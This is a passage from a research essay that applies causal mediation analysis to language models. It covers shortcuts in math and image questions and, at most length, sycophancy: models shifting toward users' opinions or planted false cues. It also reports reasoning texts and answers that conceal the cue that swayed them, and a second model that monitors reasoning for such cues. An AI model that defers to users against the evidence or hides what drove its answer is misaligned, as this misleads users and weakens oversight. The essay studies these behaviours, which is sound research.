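| Direct, numbers | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 → 130 |
| Total, numbers | 87 candies shared among 29 friends | 35 candies shared among 5 friends | 3 → 7 |
| Direct, wording | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets each | 102 → 102 |
| Total, text | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17 → 29 |

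The classroom problem ends "The number of classrooms that the school has is", and the model has to continue with a number, without any written reasoning. Let P be its probabilities for the possible answers before the change and P′ its probabilities afterward. The two effects of the numbers are averages of a distance δ between P and P′:

- Direct effect = average of δ(P, P′) over new numbers that give the same result
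- Total effect = average of δ(P, P′) over all new numbers

In the simpler version, δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model answers 130 for 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each but 120 for 65 buildings with 2 each. The answer changed although the correct result is 130 in both cases, so this pair adds to the direct effect. If the school changes to 12 buildings with 10 classrooms each, the model should switch to 120, which adds to the total effect. An ideal model would have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect close to 1.

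The other version of δ uses the model's confidence in the old result *g* and the new result *g′*:

δ = ½ × [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

If the probability of 130 falls from 0.60 to 0.02 and that of 120 rises from 0.05 to 0.50, δ is ½ × (29 + 9) = 19. Dividing by small probabilities can make δ very large. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the total effect of the numbers was 1,000 times the direct effect by this measure. But the model's most probable answer changed only 5.2 percentage points more often when the result changed than when it stayed the same.

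Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models, then a few from the LLaMA family. GPT-3 Davinci-003 did best. It changed its answer in 17% of cases when the numbers in a problem changed but the correct result did not, which is the direct effect of the numbers. Its total effect exceeded its direct effect by 84 points for numbers and 76 points for wording. On problems with three numbers instead of two, however, the direct effect of the numbers rose to 87%.

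The direct effect in this design is less informative than one measured by transplanting reasoning. An experimenter can place any reasoning after any prompt, but cannot change the fact that 12 buildings with 10 classrooms each have 120 classrooms, not 130. The direct effect therefore covers only changes that preserve the result, while the total effect averages over a different set of changes. Their difference is useful, but it is not an indirect effect as defined earlier.

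A direct effect also does not prove that the model used a shortcut. A model that solves both versions correctly never changes its answer, so every change means it made at least one error. That error could come from the model's familiarity with a particular number, as Stolfo and colleagues suspect, or from an ordinary mistake in calculation. Three-number problems usually need two calculations, and Davinci-003 had to answer without writing down the result of the first, so much of the rise to 87% may reflect calculation errors.

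### How current models handle altered problems

Good models no longer show that fragility on school mathematics. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that varies the names and numbers in school math problems. When the model reasoned in writing, these changes lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. New numbers usually change the correct result, so these figures don't measure direct effects, but they do rule out a model that gives unstable answers to most problems.

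Wording and format can still matter on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. All the models handled substitutions of meaning relatively well, but some open models, including Qwen3, dropped to 0% on certain distortions of syntax or layout. But if a model can barely read the distorted text, its failure is weak evidence that it normally relies on a shortcut.

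Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, also compare content with surface form, but reverse the labels. They treat the effect of a question's content as direct and its surface form as the mediator. Changing the content also changes some of the words, so they approximate the direct effect as the share of answers that change when both content and form change, minus the share that change when only the form does. For "What is 50 times 20?", they might hide the number 50 to change both, and the word "is" to change only the form. If the first kind of change alters 90% of answers and the second alters 20%, the approximate direct effect is 70 percentage points.

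A large direct effect is a good sign in Han and colleagues' study, whereas it is a bad sign in Stolfo's. Han and colleagues found that closed models such as GPT relied more on content, while open models such as Llama were more sensitive to form, although this sensitivity was lower in larger models.

### Subtracting the effect of the question

A model that answers questions about images can use the question as a shortcut and ignore the image. In one early dataset, always answering "tennis" to questions about sports was correct about 40% of the time, and always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was correct about 90% of the time. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, tried to remove this shortcut each time the model answered.

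Their graph has three paths to the answer, one from the question *q* alone, one from the image *v* alone, and one from the knowledge *k* that combines the two. Z is the model's score for one candidate answer, and an asterisk marks an input that the model does not receive.

- Total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)
- Natural direct effect of the question = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*)
- Total indirect effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*)

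The third line is the first minus the second, and the model gives the answer with the largest value on that line. Earlier methods trained a separate question-only branch and then discarded it, which amounts to using the natural indirect effect. Niu and colleagues keep the interaction between question and image, because the question "What color are the bananas?" should still narrow the answers to colors.

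A neural network can't process a missing input, so they replace each missing score with a constant, *c*, that is the same for every answer. In one version of the method, the total indirect effect is:

log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

The three *z* terms are the scores from the three paths, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The invented scores below are for a photograph of green bananas.

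| | Yellow | Green | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the question, z_q | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Score from the other two paths, z_v + z_k | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Final score without subtraction | **−0.05** | −0.08 | −4.02 |
| After subtraction, c = 5 | **−0.05** | −0.08 | −4.02 |
| After subtraction, c = 0 | 0.00 | **0.23** | 0.00 |
| After subtraction, c = −5 | 6.95 | 8.92 | **9.98** |

Without subtraction, the model answers "yellow" because bananas usually are yellow. With *c* at 0, it correctly answers "green". A high *c* makes the subtraction ineffective, while a low *c* removes so much of the question's influence that the model answers "seven". Niu and colleagues conclude that a very low *c* would also leave the bias in place, but this relies on replacing the subtracted term with a single constant for all answers. In the exact formula, log σ(x) is close to x when x is very negative, so the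 subtracted term still differs between answers. They avoid both extremes by choosing *c* so that the question-only probabilities are about as concentrated as the complete ones.

### The gains and where they came from

The main test was VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A method that included the subtraction raised accuracy from 38.46% to 55.05% with the base model S-MRL and from 39.74% to 53.55% with the base model UpDn. On VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 60.94% with S-MRL and barely changed with UpDn. The training method also contributed to the gains, since S-MRL reached 48.27% when it was trained with the extra branches but answered without the subtraction.

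The result depended heavily on the reference value. When Niu and colleagues replaced the uniform constant with values that followed the frequency of answers in training, accuracy was 38.06%, slightly below the original model's. When they let the model learn a separate value for each answer, accuracy was 27.52%.

Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where S-MRL rose from 42.85% to 90.61%. On questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number, S-MRL rose only from 43.20% to 45.61%, and UpDn got slightly worse. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) explain that yes/no gains on this benchmark are suspect because answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, so a method can score well by favoring whatever was rare in training. A program they built to guess at random in this way, using only the first few words of each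 question, got 83% of the yes/no questions right.

Teney and colleagues did not test Niu's method, but Niu's supplementary results suggest the same problem. The S-MRL version that scored 90.61% on yes/no questions in the test set scored only 66.24% on held-out questions with the same distribution of answers as the training set. A model that had learned to use the image should not do so much worse when the usual answers are right.

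A similar subtraction is now common in language models that process images. Visual contrastive decoding runs a model on a question q with both the real image v and a noisy copy v\*, then calculates each score as Z(v, q) + α × [Z(v, q) − Z(v\*, q)]. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, show that the part in brackets is essentially Niu's total indirect effect, and α controls its weight. They extend the method to several altered images and several wordings of the question.

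There is now only weak evidence that this subtraction makes models describe images more accurately. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image, "highly misleading". *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that contrastive decoding does not reduce such errors, and attributes the gains to a change in how the model selects its words.

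### Questions that models answer without the image

The evidence that the shortcut exists has held up much better than the evidence that the remedy works. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described images they had not been shown. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, outperformed both the frontier models and radiologists on new questions from the same dataset.

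These percentages include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% correctly with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, the total effect of question and image is 51 percentage points. The direct effect of the question alone is 23 points, or 45% of the total, which is still large.

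*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' neglect of images to how they are trained. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best one that uses them, and the difference equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers are predictable from the question, this difference is small, so training does little to make the model use the image. Standard training data also contain no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns to say that it can't see what the question is about.

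There is also more than one way to remove an image, and the choice affects the estimate. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. A researcher who used the first condition as the reference would therefore find a smaller direct effect of the question. Other studies use different references:

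- *Residual Decoding* (2026) averages the model's predictions over possible images.
- *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) lets the model process the image in its early layers, then blocks later layers from using it.
- Ahmed and colleagues use blank images as well as real images that don't match the question. After they trained models to decline in such cases, the remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

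Even with a suitable reference, comparing answers can miss a shortcut or suggest one that isn't there. For example, a model might answer "yellow" without an image of a banana because bananas are usually yellow, and give the same answer with the image because it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison only as a proxy for whether a model ignored an image. Blocking attention gives different information, but the result depends on the order of the prompt. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, blocking the answer from attending to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came after the image, but had no effect when the question came first.

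### Who decides which path is legitimate?

In each of these studies, someone must decide which influences a model should ignore. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) made this easy by adding actors' names to film reviews so that the names predicted whether a review was positive. Early layers built up information about the name, and later attention heads used it to change the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also assumes that the shortcut is already known. For example, if a model is meant to infer people's occupations from their biographies, someone might name gender as the shortcut. A second model then rewrites the names and pronouns but leaves the job descriptions unchanged.

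If the designer leaves a legitimate path out of the causal graph, the analysis will count correct behavior as a shortcut. Suppose two problems both require dividing 130 by 40. In one, 40 people share 130 liters equally, so each gets 3.25 liters. In the other, 130 people need seats on 40-seat buses, so they need 4 buses. If the graph includes only the numbers and the operation, the analysis would count the difference between the model's answers as an unwanted effect of wording. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only whole-number results.

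Some shortcuts use only relevant features. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a path-finding task in which models learned to follow the edges of a graph without planning a route. The edges are essential to the task, so the problem is how the model uses them. Changing the edges while keeping the correct route fixed might reveal unstable answers, but it would be wrong to label the edges as spurious.

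The hardest case is a surface feature that does help predict the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond the core feature in training, but adds none when the model is in use. By this definition, the same feature can be a shortcut in one setting and useful evidence in another.

Suppose 80% of the bananas in users' photographs are yellow and the rest are green. One photograph is blurred, and what it shows is twice as likely if the bananas are green. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of yellow, and the image halves them to 2 to 1, so the model should answer yellow. If the model discards everything it inferred about bananas from the question, it has only the evidence from the image, so it will answer green and be wrong two thirds of the time. If yellow and green bananas were equally common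 in users' photographs, green would be the better answer and discarding that information would help. To decide whether to discard it, the designer has to know how common each color is where the model will be used, which can't be learned by measuring the direct effect.

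## Can the split tell deference from a reasonable use of what the user says?

A user's opinion, like the usual color of bananas, can be useful evidence when a model is unsure of an answer, so a direct effect of that opinion may be reasonable. An indirect effect may be deference if the model changed its reasoning to fit the opinion. To judge either effect, we need some idea of how much the opinion should have changed the answer.

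### How far should an opinion move the answer?

Suppose a question has four options and a model gives B a probability of 0.20. A user who gets 80% of such questions right then says the answer is B. When this user is wrong, they are equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The user therefore says B with probability 0.80 if B is right and 0.20/3 = 0.067 if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new probability of B:

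(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.067) = 0.75

A shift of 0.55 could therefore be fully justified. In the first atmosphere example, the user's opinion raised the probability of oxygen from 5% to 35%. If the user was this reliable, the same calculation would justify a rise to 39%, so the model moved slightly too little.

The result depends on how the user's errors are distributed. Oxygen is a popular wrong answer, so a mistaken user is especially likely to choose it. If three quarters of the user's wrong answers were B, the warranted probability in the four-option example would be 0.57 instead of 0.75. The calculation also assumes that the user and the model err independently. If both learned the same misconception from the same websites, the user's agreement provides less evidence.

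A model can shift by exactly the right amount without weighing the evidence. For example, a model that copied the user in 69% of runs and ignored them in the rest would also reach 0.75. Varying the user's reliability distinguishes this model from one that weighs the evidence.

| How often the user is right | Warranted probability of B | Model that copies in 69% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
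| 50% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Bayes' rule sets a standard for the total effect but not for each route. In the main example, the probability of B rose from 0.10 to 0.30 with only the cue, 0.40 with only the altered reasoning and 0.90 with both. The odds of B (the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) therefore rose by factors of 3.9, 6 and 81. An opinion from a user who is right 80% of the time justifies a factor of 12. The combined effect far exceeds that limit, even though the effect of each route alone is within it.

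This could happen if the model used the same opinion twice, once while writing its reasoning and again while choosing its answer. Two updates by a factor of 12 would multiply the odds by 144. An experimenter who looked at only the natural direct effect or only the natural indirect effect would find nothing excessive.

### The employment analogy

Pearl motivates the natural direct effect with a US court ruling on employment discrimination. The central question in the ruling was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had stayed the same. Race is the treatment, the applicant's qualifications are the mediator, and the hiring decision is the outcome. Employers have to show that race does not directly influence their decisions, even if it affects them through qualifications. According to Robins and colleagues, discrimination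 has taken place if the natural direct effect is not zero.

For some users and some questions, the user's opinion is a good reason to believe something, so its direct effect on the answer isn't always deference. Every direct effect would count as deference if we treated the opinion like race in a hiring case and the written reasoning like qualifications. But the law prohibits the direct effect of race because it has already ruled out race as a reason for hiring, and no such rule excludes a user's opinion as a reason for belief.

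The other half of the analogy, that mediated effects are acceptable, is disputed even for employment. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of a physical fitness test that men and women pass at different rates. Using the test may be fair when hiring construction workers but not accountants, even though the path from gender through the test to the decision is the same. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) counts effects through "redlining attributes" as indirect discrimination. Redlining was the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods, which let lenders exclude Black applicants without asking about race.

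Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a mediator "resolving" if people accept the way the protected attribute influences it. In their example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. This clears the university only if department choice is a resolving variable, which someone has to decide before the analysis begins. Kilbertus and colleagues contrast a skeptical starting point, which treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, with a benevolent one, which allows every path except those through a proxy such as a name.

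Written reasoning is harder to justify as a resolving variable than qualifications are, because the model writes it after reading the user's opinion. A closer comparison is an employer who gives Black applicants lower scores for the same interview answers and then hires strictly by score. Race has no direct effect on the decision once the scores are fixed, yet the employer has discriminated. Something similar happened when metadata pointed to the option "open" and the model then argued that an electrical path must be "unobstructed".

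### Separating content from endorsement

A user's message can change a model's answer through its content or its endorsement. Content is any fact or argument that would count equally whoever supplied it, and endorsement is the information that a particular person holds the view. "I think it's oxygen" is almost pure endorsement, while "plants release oxygen all day" is content, though it supports the conclusion poorly. Both can be evidence, but the value of content depends on whether it is true and relevant, while the value of endorsement depends on how reliable the speaker is.

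Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models, holding the content fixed and changing who supplied it. After a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it a passage supporting the right answer, introduced either as "a reference note" or with the words "I think". On average, the models corrected themselves 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the passage came from the user. Special deference to users would produce the opposite result. However, "I think" also expresses doubt and "reference note" suggests a checked source, so the comparison changes more than the speaker.

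The same models often gave way to a user who offered no supporting content. When a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "I think the answer is [wrong answer]. Are you sure?" Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers on average, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 73.6%. Subtracting these rates from the correction rates would not isolate the effect of content, because the two tests use different questions: a model has to start out right in this test and wrong in the correction test.

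Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took hard exam questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, and varied the source of that claim. They tested two GPT-5.6 models along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from an unspecified third party, consistent with the stronger effect of first-person opinions reported by Wang, Li and colleagues. But the models followed experts, reference works and groups of independent sources far more often than the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

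The researchers also told the models how often a source had been right on earlier questions, and the models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. This rules out the fixed-rate copying in the last column of the table above, but does not show that the models moved by the right amount. The researchers had the source endorse the wrong option that another model found most plausible, which is probably also the one a mistaken person would pick. The endorsements were therefore weaker evidence than a calculation that assumes evenly spread errors would suggest.

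In another test, the models read either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong opinion had a similar effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to please whoever is reading. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, because a habit learned from training on human approval could persist without an audience. In both conditions, the models also read that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any attempt to please.

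A model that rarely adopts users' answers may be resisting suggestions in general rather than judging which ones are right. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks far less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between the two speakers, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues note that the difference between models could simply reflect how strongly each holds its first answer.

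### Using the model's own probabilities as the standard

Many questions put to chatbots have no answer key, and nobody knows how reliable the user is. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a model's answers with each other. They ask the model how probable an outcome is, such as a successful negotiation, and how probable a piece of evidence would be in each of two cases, if the outcome will occur and if it won't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the outcome that the model should report after seeing the evidence. They ask the model for that probability three times: with the evidence alone, with an added statement that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and with the same belief attributed to the user ("I") instead.

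For example, suppose a model initially gives an outcome a probability of 0.50 and assigns the evidence twice the probability if the outcome will occur as if it won't. Bayes' rule then gives 0.67. Suppose the model answers 0.70 with the evidence alone, 0.75 when Maria expects the outcome and 0.80 when the user does. The first measure in *BASIL* is the change in log-odds between the answer with Maria's belief and the answer with the user's, here 0.29. The second is the change in the model's error against 0.67, which grows from 0.03 with the evidence alone to 0.13 with the user's belief.

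By the first measure, all six models in the main comparison moved further toward the user's belief than toward the same belief from a third party. The extra shift was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 76%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 0.07, enough to raise 50% to just under 52%. For GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the total shift also occurred when the belief came from the third party. This measure treats the shift toward the third party's belief as reasonable, so it works only if the user and the third party are equally well informed.

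The second measure has a more serious problem because its target probability leaves out the user's opinion, even though Atwell and colleagues write that a rational agent should treat that opinion as evidence. In the example, counting the opinion of a user who is right 80% of the time about such outcomes would raise the target from 0.67 to 0.89. The model's 0.80 would then be too low, although *BASIL* scores it as too high.

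The paper also reports that sycophancy increases error in cases where a model already overestimates the outcome. This follows from how the researchers chose the cases, since an opinion that raises an already high estimate must increase the error. Where a model underestimates the outcome, raising the estimate usually brings it closer to the target, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason.

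### Opposite stances on the same content

Bhalla and Gligorić avoid the need for a third party by reversing the user's stance. Their score, SWAY, compares how often a model gives an answer after a remark that leans toward it ("I think maybe it's A") with how often it does so after one that leans away ("I think it's not A"). The comparison uses a base-10 logarithmic scale. Because the question and its facts stay the same, any difference comes from the stance. The remarks vary in certainty and grammatical form.

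On 500 moral disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means the model gave an answer about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned toward it. On contested yes/no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from the user's view, averaging −0.06, and −0.35 when the user sounded certain.

A score above zero isolates the effect of the user's endorsement, but it does not prove deference. Suppose a reader has no idea of the answers to a set of yes/no questions but knows that the user is right 80% of the time. If the reader says yes as often as yes is likely to be right, they will say it to 80% of the questions when the user leans toward yes and 20% when the user leans toward no. Their score is log₁₀ 4 = 0.60, higher than Mistral's on the moral disputes. Scores tended to rise with the user's certainty, which Bhalla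 and Gligorić attribute to social pressure. But users who are more certain may also be right more often, in which case some increase is warranted.

The results for different grammatical forms are harder to explain as a use of evidence. When Llama 4 Scout judged which of two responses was better, its score was 1.83 for high-certainty commands but 0.02 for high-certainty questions. Phrasing an opinion as a command gives no new reason to believe it. However, the model may have taken the command as an instruction about what to output, and following it would be different from adopting a belief.

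### Fabricated evidence against bare assertion in medicine

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared content and endorsement on the same 8,627 medical questions. Each question appeared in five conditions, one of which had no cue. In two others, either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion supported the same wrong option. In the remaining two, either a true claim or a bare assertion supported the right option. One fabricated claim was that new guidelines had shortened the time required to diagnose a manic episode to five days. The plainest assertion was "The correct answer is D."

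The table shows how often three models chose the wrong option that the false cues supported.

| Model | No cue | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The assertion was more effective in every model, with the largest advantage, 27 points, in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with the fabricated evidence and to 44% with the assertion. When the cues were true, the assertion's advantage was only 2 to 4 points, but every model chose the supported option more than 88% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

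A model with the relevant knowledge can check a clinical claim, but it must also infer which option the claim supports. An assertion names the option and gives the model nothing to check. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of endorsement with the advantage of naming the answer.

The stated source mattered more than anything else the researchers examined. An assertion attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points. An assertion with no stated source raised it by 53 points, and "The patient states that the correct answer is A" raised it by only 4. All three forms name a letter, so copying the letter cannot explain the difference. The model seems to have given less weight to the patient, who was likely to be an unreliable source. The benchmark assigned one source to each question, but not at random, so differences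 between the questions may explain part of the gap.

None of these cues is a user's opinion, so the results are not rates of sycophancy. An unattributed "The correct answer is D" after the options resembles an answer key, which a reader should usually follow. But real guidelines do not give the letters of exam answers, so the most effective cue should have raised some suspicion.

The visible answers rarely revealed what had influenced them. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the three models' responses didn't mention the false assertion in 73%, 93% and 87% of cases, compared with 10%, 54% and 52% for the fabricated evidence. Most of the responses that didn't mention the assertion had adopted it (61% to 88%), but few of those that didn't mention the evidence had adopted it (2% to 15%). In the two models with visible reasoning, 81% to 98% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue. A second model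 that read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected 78% of the answers that followed a false cue, with 5% false alarms. The best detection rate from responses alone was 32%. The researchers had based the second model's instructions on the same data, so both detection rates may be too high for new cases.

### When evidence and assertion enter the reasoning

Linzmayer and Elhadad also ran partial transplants on 40 reasoning texts from the DeepSeek model, 20 for each kind of false cue, all of which ended in the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each text after every fourth sentence and sampled 30 continuations from each cut. The probability of the cued answer typically reached 50% after 35% of the text when the cue was fabricated evidence, and after 72% when it was a bare assertion.

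A simple explanation fits this pattern. The model can build an argument from fabricated evidence, so the text soon favors the wrong option on its own. An assertion gives the model nothing to argue from, so the text can leave the answer open until the model writes its conclusion with the assertion still in the prompt. Much of the assertion's influence would then be direct at first and would enter the text only near the end.

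However, the experiment has no matched texts written without a cue, so 0.72 may be the point at which this model normally commits to an answer. If so, the assertion did not change the timing, and only the fabricated evidence made the model commit earlier.

The researchers repeated the test on 40 texts in which the model had silently resisted the cue, but left the cue in the prompt. The probability of the cued answer fell to 50% after 29% of the text when the cue was fabricated evidence, and after 55% when it was the assertion. The order is the same as before, but this test also lacks texts written without a cue.

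### Reading a result by cause and by route

These experiments test which parts of the message change the answer, and transplants test the route by which they do so. Knowing both makes a result easier to interpret.

| What moved the answer | Through the written reasoning | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The model examines the user's argument in writing and accepts it | The model uses a fact from the message without writing about it |
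| Endorsement | The model writes that the user is probably right, or builds a case for the user's answer | The answer moves toward the user although the reasoning is the same |

Every cell can include both deference and reasonable use of what the user says. Accepting a bad argument is an error of judgment even when the model examines it openly. A direct response to an endorsement is reasonable if its size matches the speaker's reliability. The most suspect cell is the one where the model builds a case for the user's answer, because a reader would mistake that case for content-based reasoning.

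An experimenter could fill in the table by splitting the message into components, as Robins and colleagues split cigarettes into nicotine and everything else. The prompt would contain the argument alone, the endorsement alone, both, or neither. The model would write its reasoning under each of these four prompts, and the experimenter would then place each piece of reasoning after each prompt, giving 16 combinations. The argument and the endorsement can interact, just as the cue and the reasoning can, so their separate effects may not add up to the effect of the whole message.

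An endorsement has to name the answer it endorses, so its effect includes any tendency to copy a letter. A prompt saying that a random draw picked B would name the letter without giving any evidence for it, so any movement toward B would be an error. The experimenter could also describe users as right 25%, 50%, 80% or 95% of the time and measure the direct effect for each. An effect that stayed the same across all four would indicate deference, while one that grew with reliability would indicate some use of evidence. Comparing the total effect with the warranted shift would show whether the model had moved more than the evidence justified.

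### Do claims of sycophancy need human judges?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of this kind use the wrong word. Sycophancy means insincere flattery to gain favor, which implies a motive and a person who experiences the flattery. They identified five common ways of measuring it: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing images with false statements, and using another language model as the grader. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They recommend terms such as "response alignment" or "agreeableness bias" when researchers have not measured this.

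The objection is right about motive. A natural direct effect describes movement toward a stated answer, and no combination of prompts and transplants can make it measure insincerity. But people's perceptions would be a poor replacement for these tests. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views, so people asked to spot flattery may be inclined to favor it.

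Human judgment is more useful for deciding how large a shift is warranted. In the Bayesian example, the warranted shift depended on someone's assumption that the user was right 80% of the time. Raters could read the question, the user's message and whatever the conversation reveals about the user, then judge how much weight the user's opinion deserves without seeing the correct answer. Withholding the answer matters because, as Shapira and colleagues argue, whether an update is reasonable depends on the support available at the time, even if the update later turns out to be wrong. If raters disagreed, their judgments would give a range of warranted shifts, and researchers could call only movement beyond that range sycophancy.

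## Does blocking the direct path make models less sycophantic?

If a developer blocks the direct path, a user's opinion can influence the answer only through the written reasoning. This helps when the reasoning is sound. But an opinion can also distort the reasoning, and some ways of blocking the direct path make a model follow its reasoning more closely.

Suppose an opinion raises the share of reasoning texts that argue for B from 10% to 50%. The model answers B after 60% of the texts that argue for B and 10% of the others, and the opinion directly adds 15 percentage points to both rates. The opinion therefore raises the probability of B from 15% to 50%, and 20 of those 35 points come through the reasoning. Training then removes the direct effect by teaching the model to follow its reasoning, so it answers B after 95% of the texts that argue for B and 2% of the others. The opinion now raises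 the probability of B from 11.3% to 48.5%, so the total effect has grown from 35 points to about 37 even though the direct effect is zero.

### Training models to rely on their reasoning

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) measured direct and indirect effects in twelve models before proposing a training method. They changed the question instead of adding a cue, for example by turning "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into a question about Neptune. Their direct effect is the accuracy lost when a model gets the new question with the old reasoning, and their indirect effect is the accuracy lost when it gets the old question with the new reasoning.

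They treat a large indirect effect as a sign that a model uses its reasoning faithfully. On school mathematics problems, the effect was 56 points for ChatGPT but only 21 for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 often recognized the altered steps as wrong and still reached the correct answer, which shouldn't count against it.

Their training method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write reasoning by preferring correct texts to irrelevant ones and to counterfactual ones, which lead to a different answer. The second learns to answer from the question *x* and the reasoning. Let r₁ be correct reasoning that leads to the right answer y₁, and r₂ counterfactual reasoning that leads to y₂. The second model minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

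1. −log P(y₁ | x, r₁)
2. −log P(y₂ | x, r₂)
3. max(0, 1 − [h(x, r₁, y₁) − h(x, r₂, y₁)])

The first loss rewards the right answer after correct reasoning, and the second rewards the wrong answer after counterfactual reasoning. The third uses *h*, the model's score for an answer, and is zero once the right answer scores at least one unit higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. The paper prints the difference in this loss with the opposite sign, which would reward a smaller gap and contradict the paper's stated aim.

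In models with 770 million parameters, FRODO was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate on four question sets than ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. In a larger model trained with FRODO, replacing the reasoning with a counterfactual text lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Paul and colleagues don't report the corresponding direct effect after training, and none of these tests includes a user's opinion. FRODO's second training loss could make sycophancy worse, because it teaches the model to accept a wrong conclusion whenever the reasoning supports it.

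*LIFT* (2025) automates a related approach. It selects training examples in which counterfactual interventions disrupted the reasoning, gives the highest-scoring ones the most weight, and also trains for accuracy.

*CASE*, Wang and colleagues' method of hiding the instruction while the model answers, addresses cues more directly. Some of its training examples add misleading context or a wrong suggested answer to the instruction but keep the original reasoning and answer. The model learns only from the answer, so this training reduces the cue's direct effect on the answer when the reasoning is held fixed. Other examples supply reasoning for a wrong answer and train the model to give that answer. The model learns to ignore a cue once the reasoning is complete, but not to keep the cue from distorting the reasoning.

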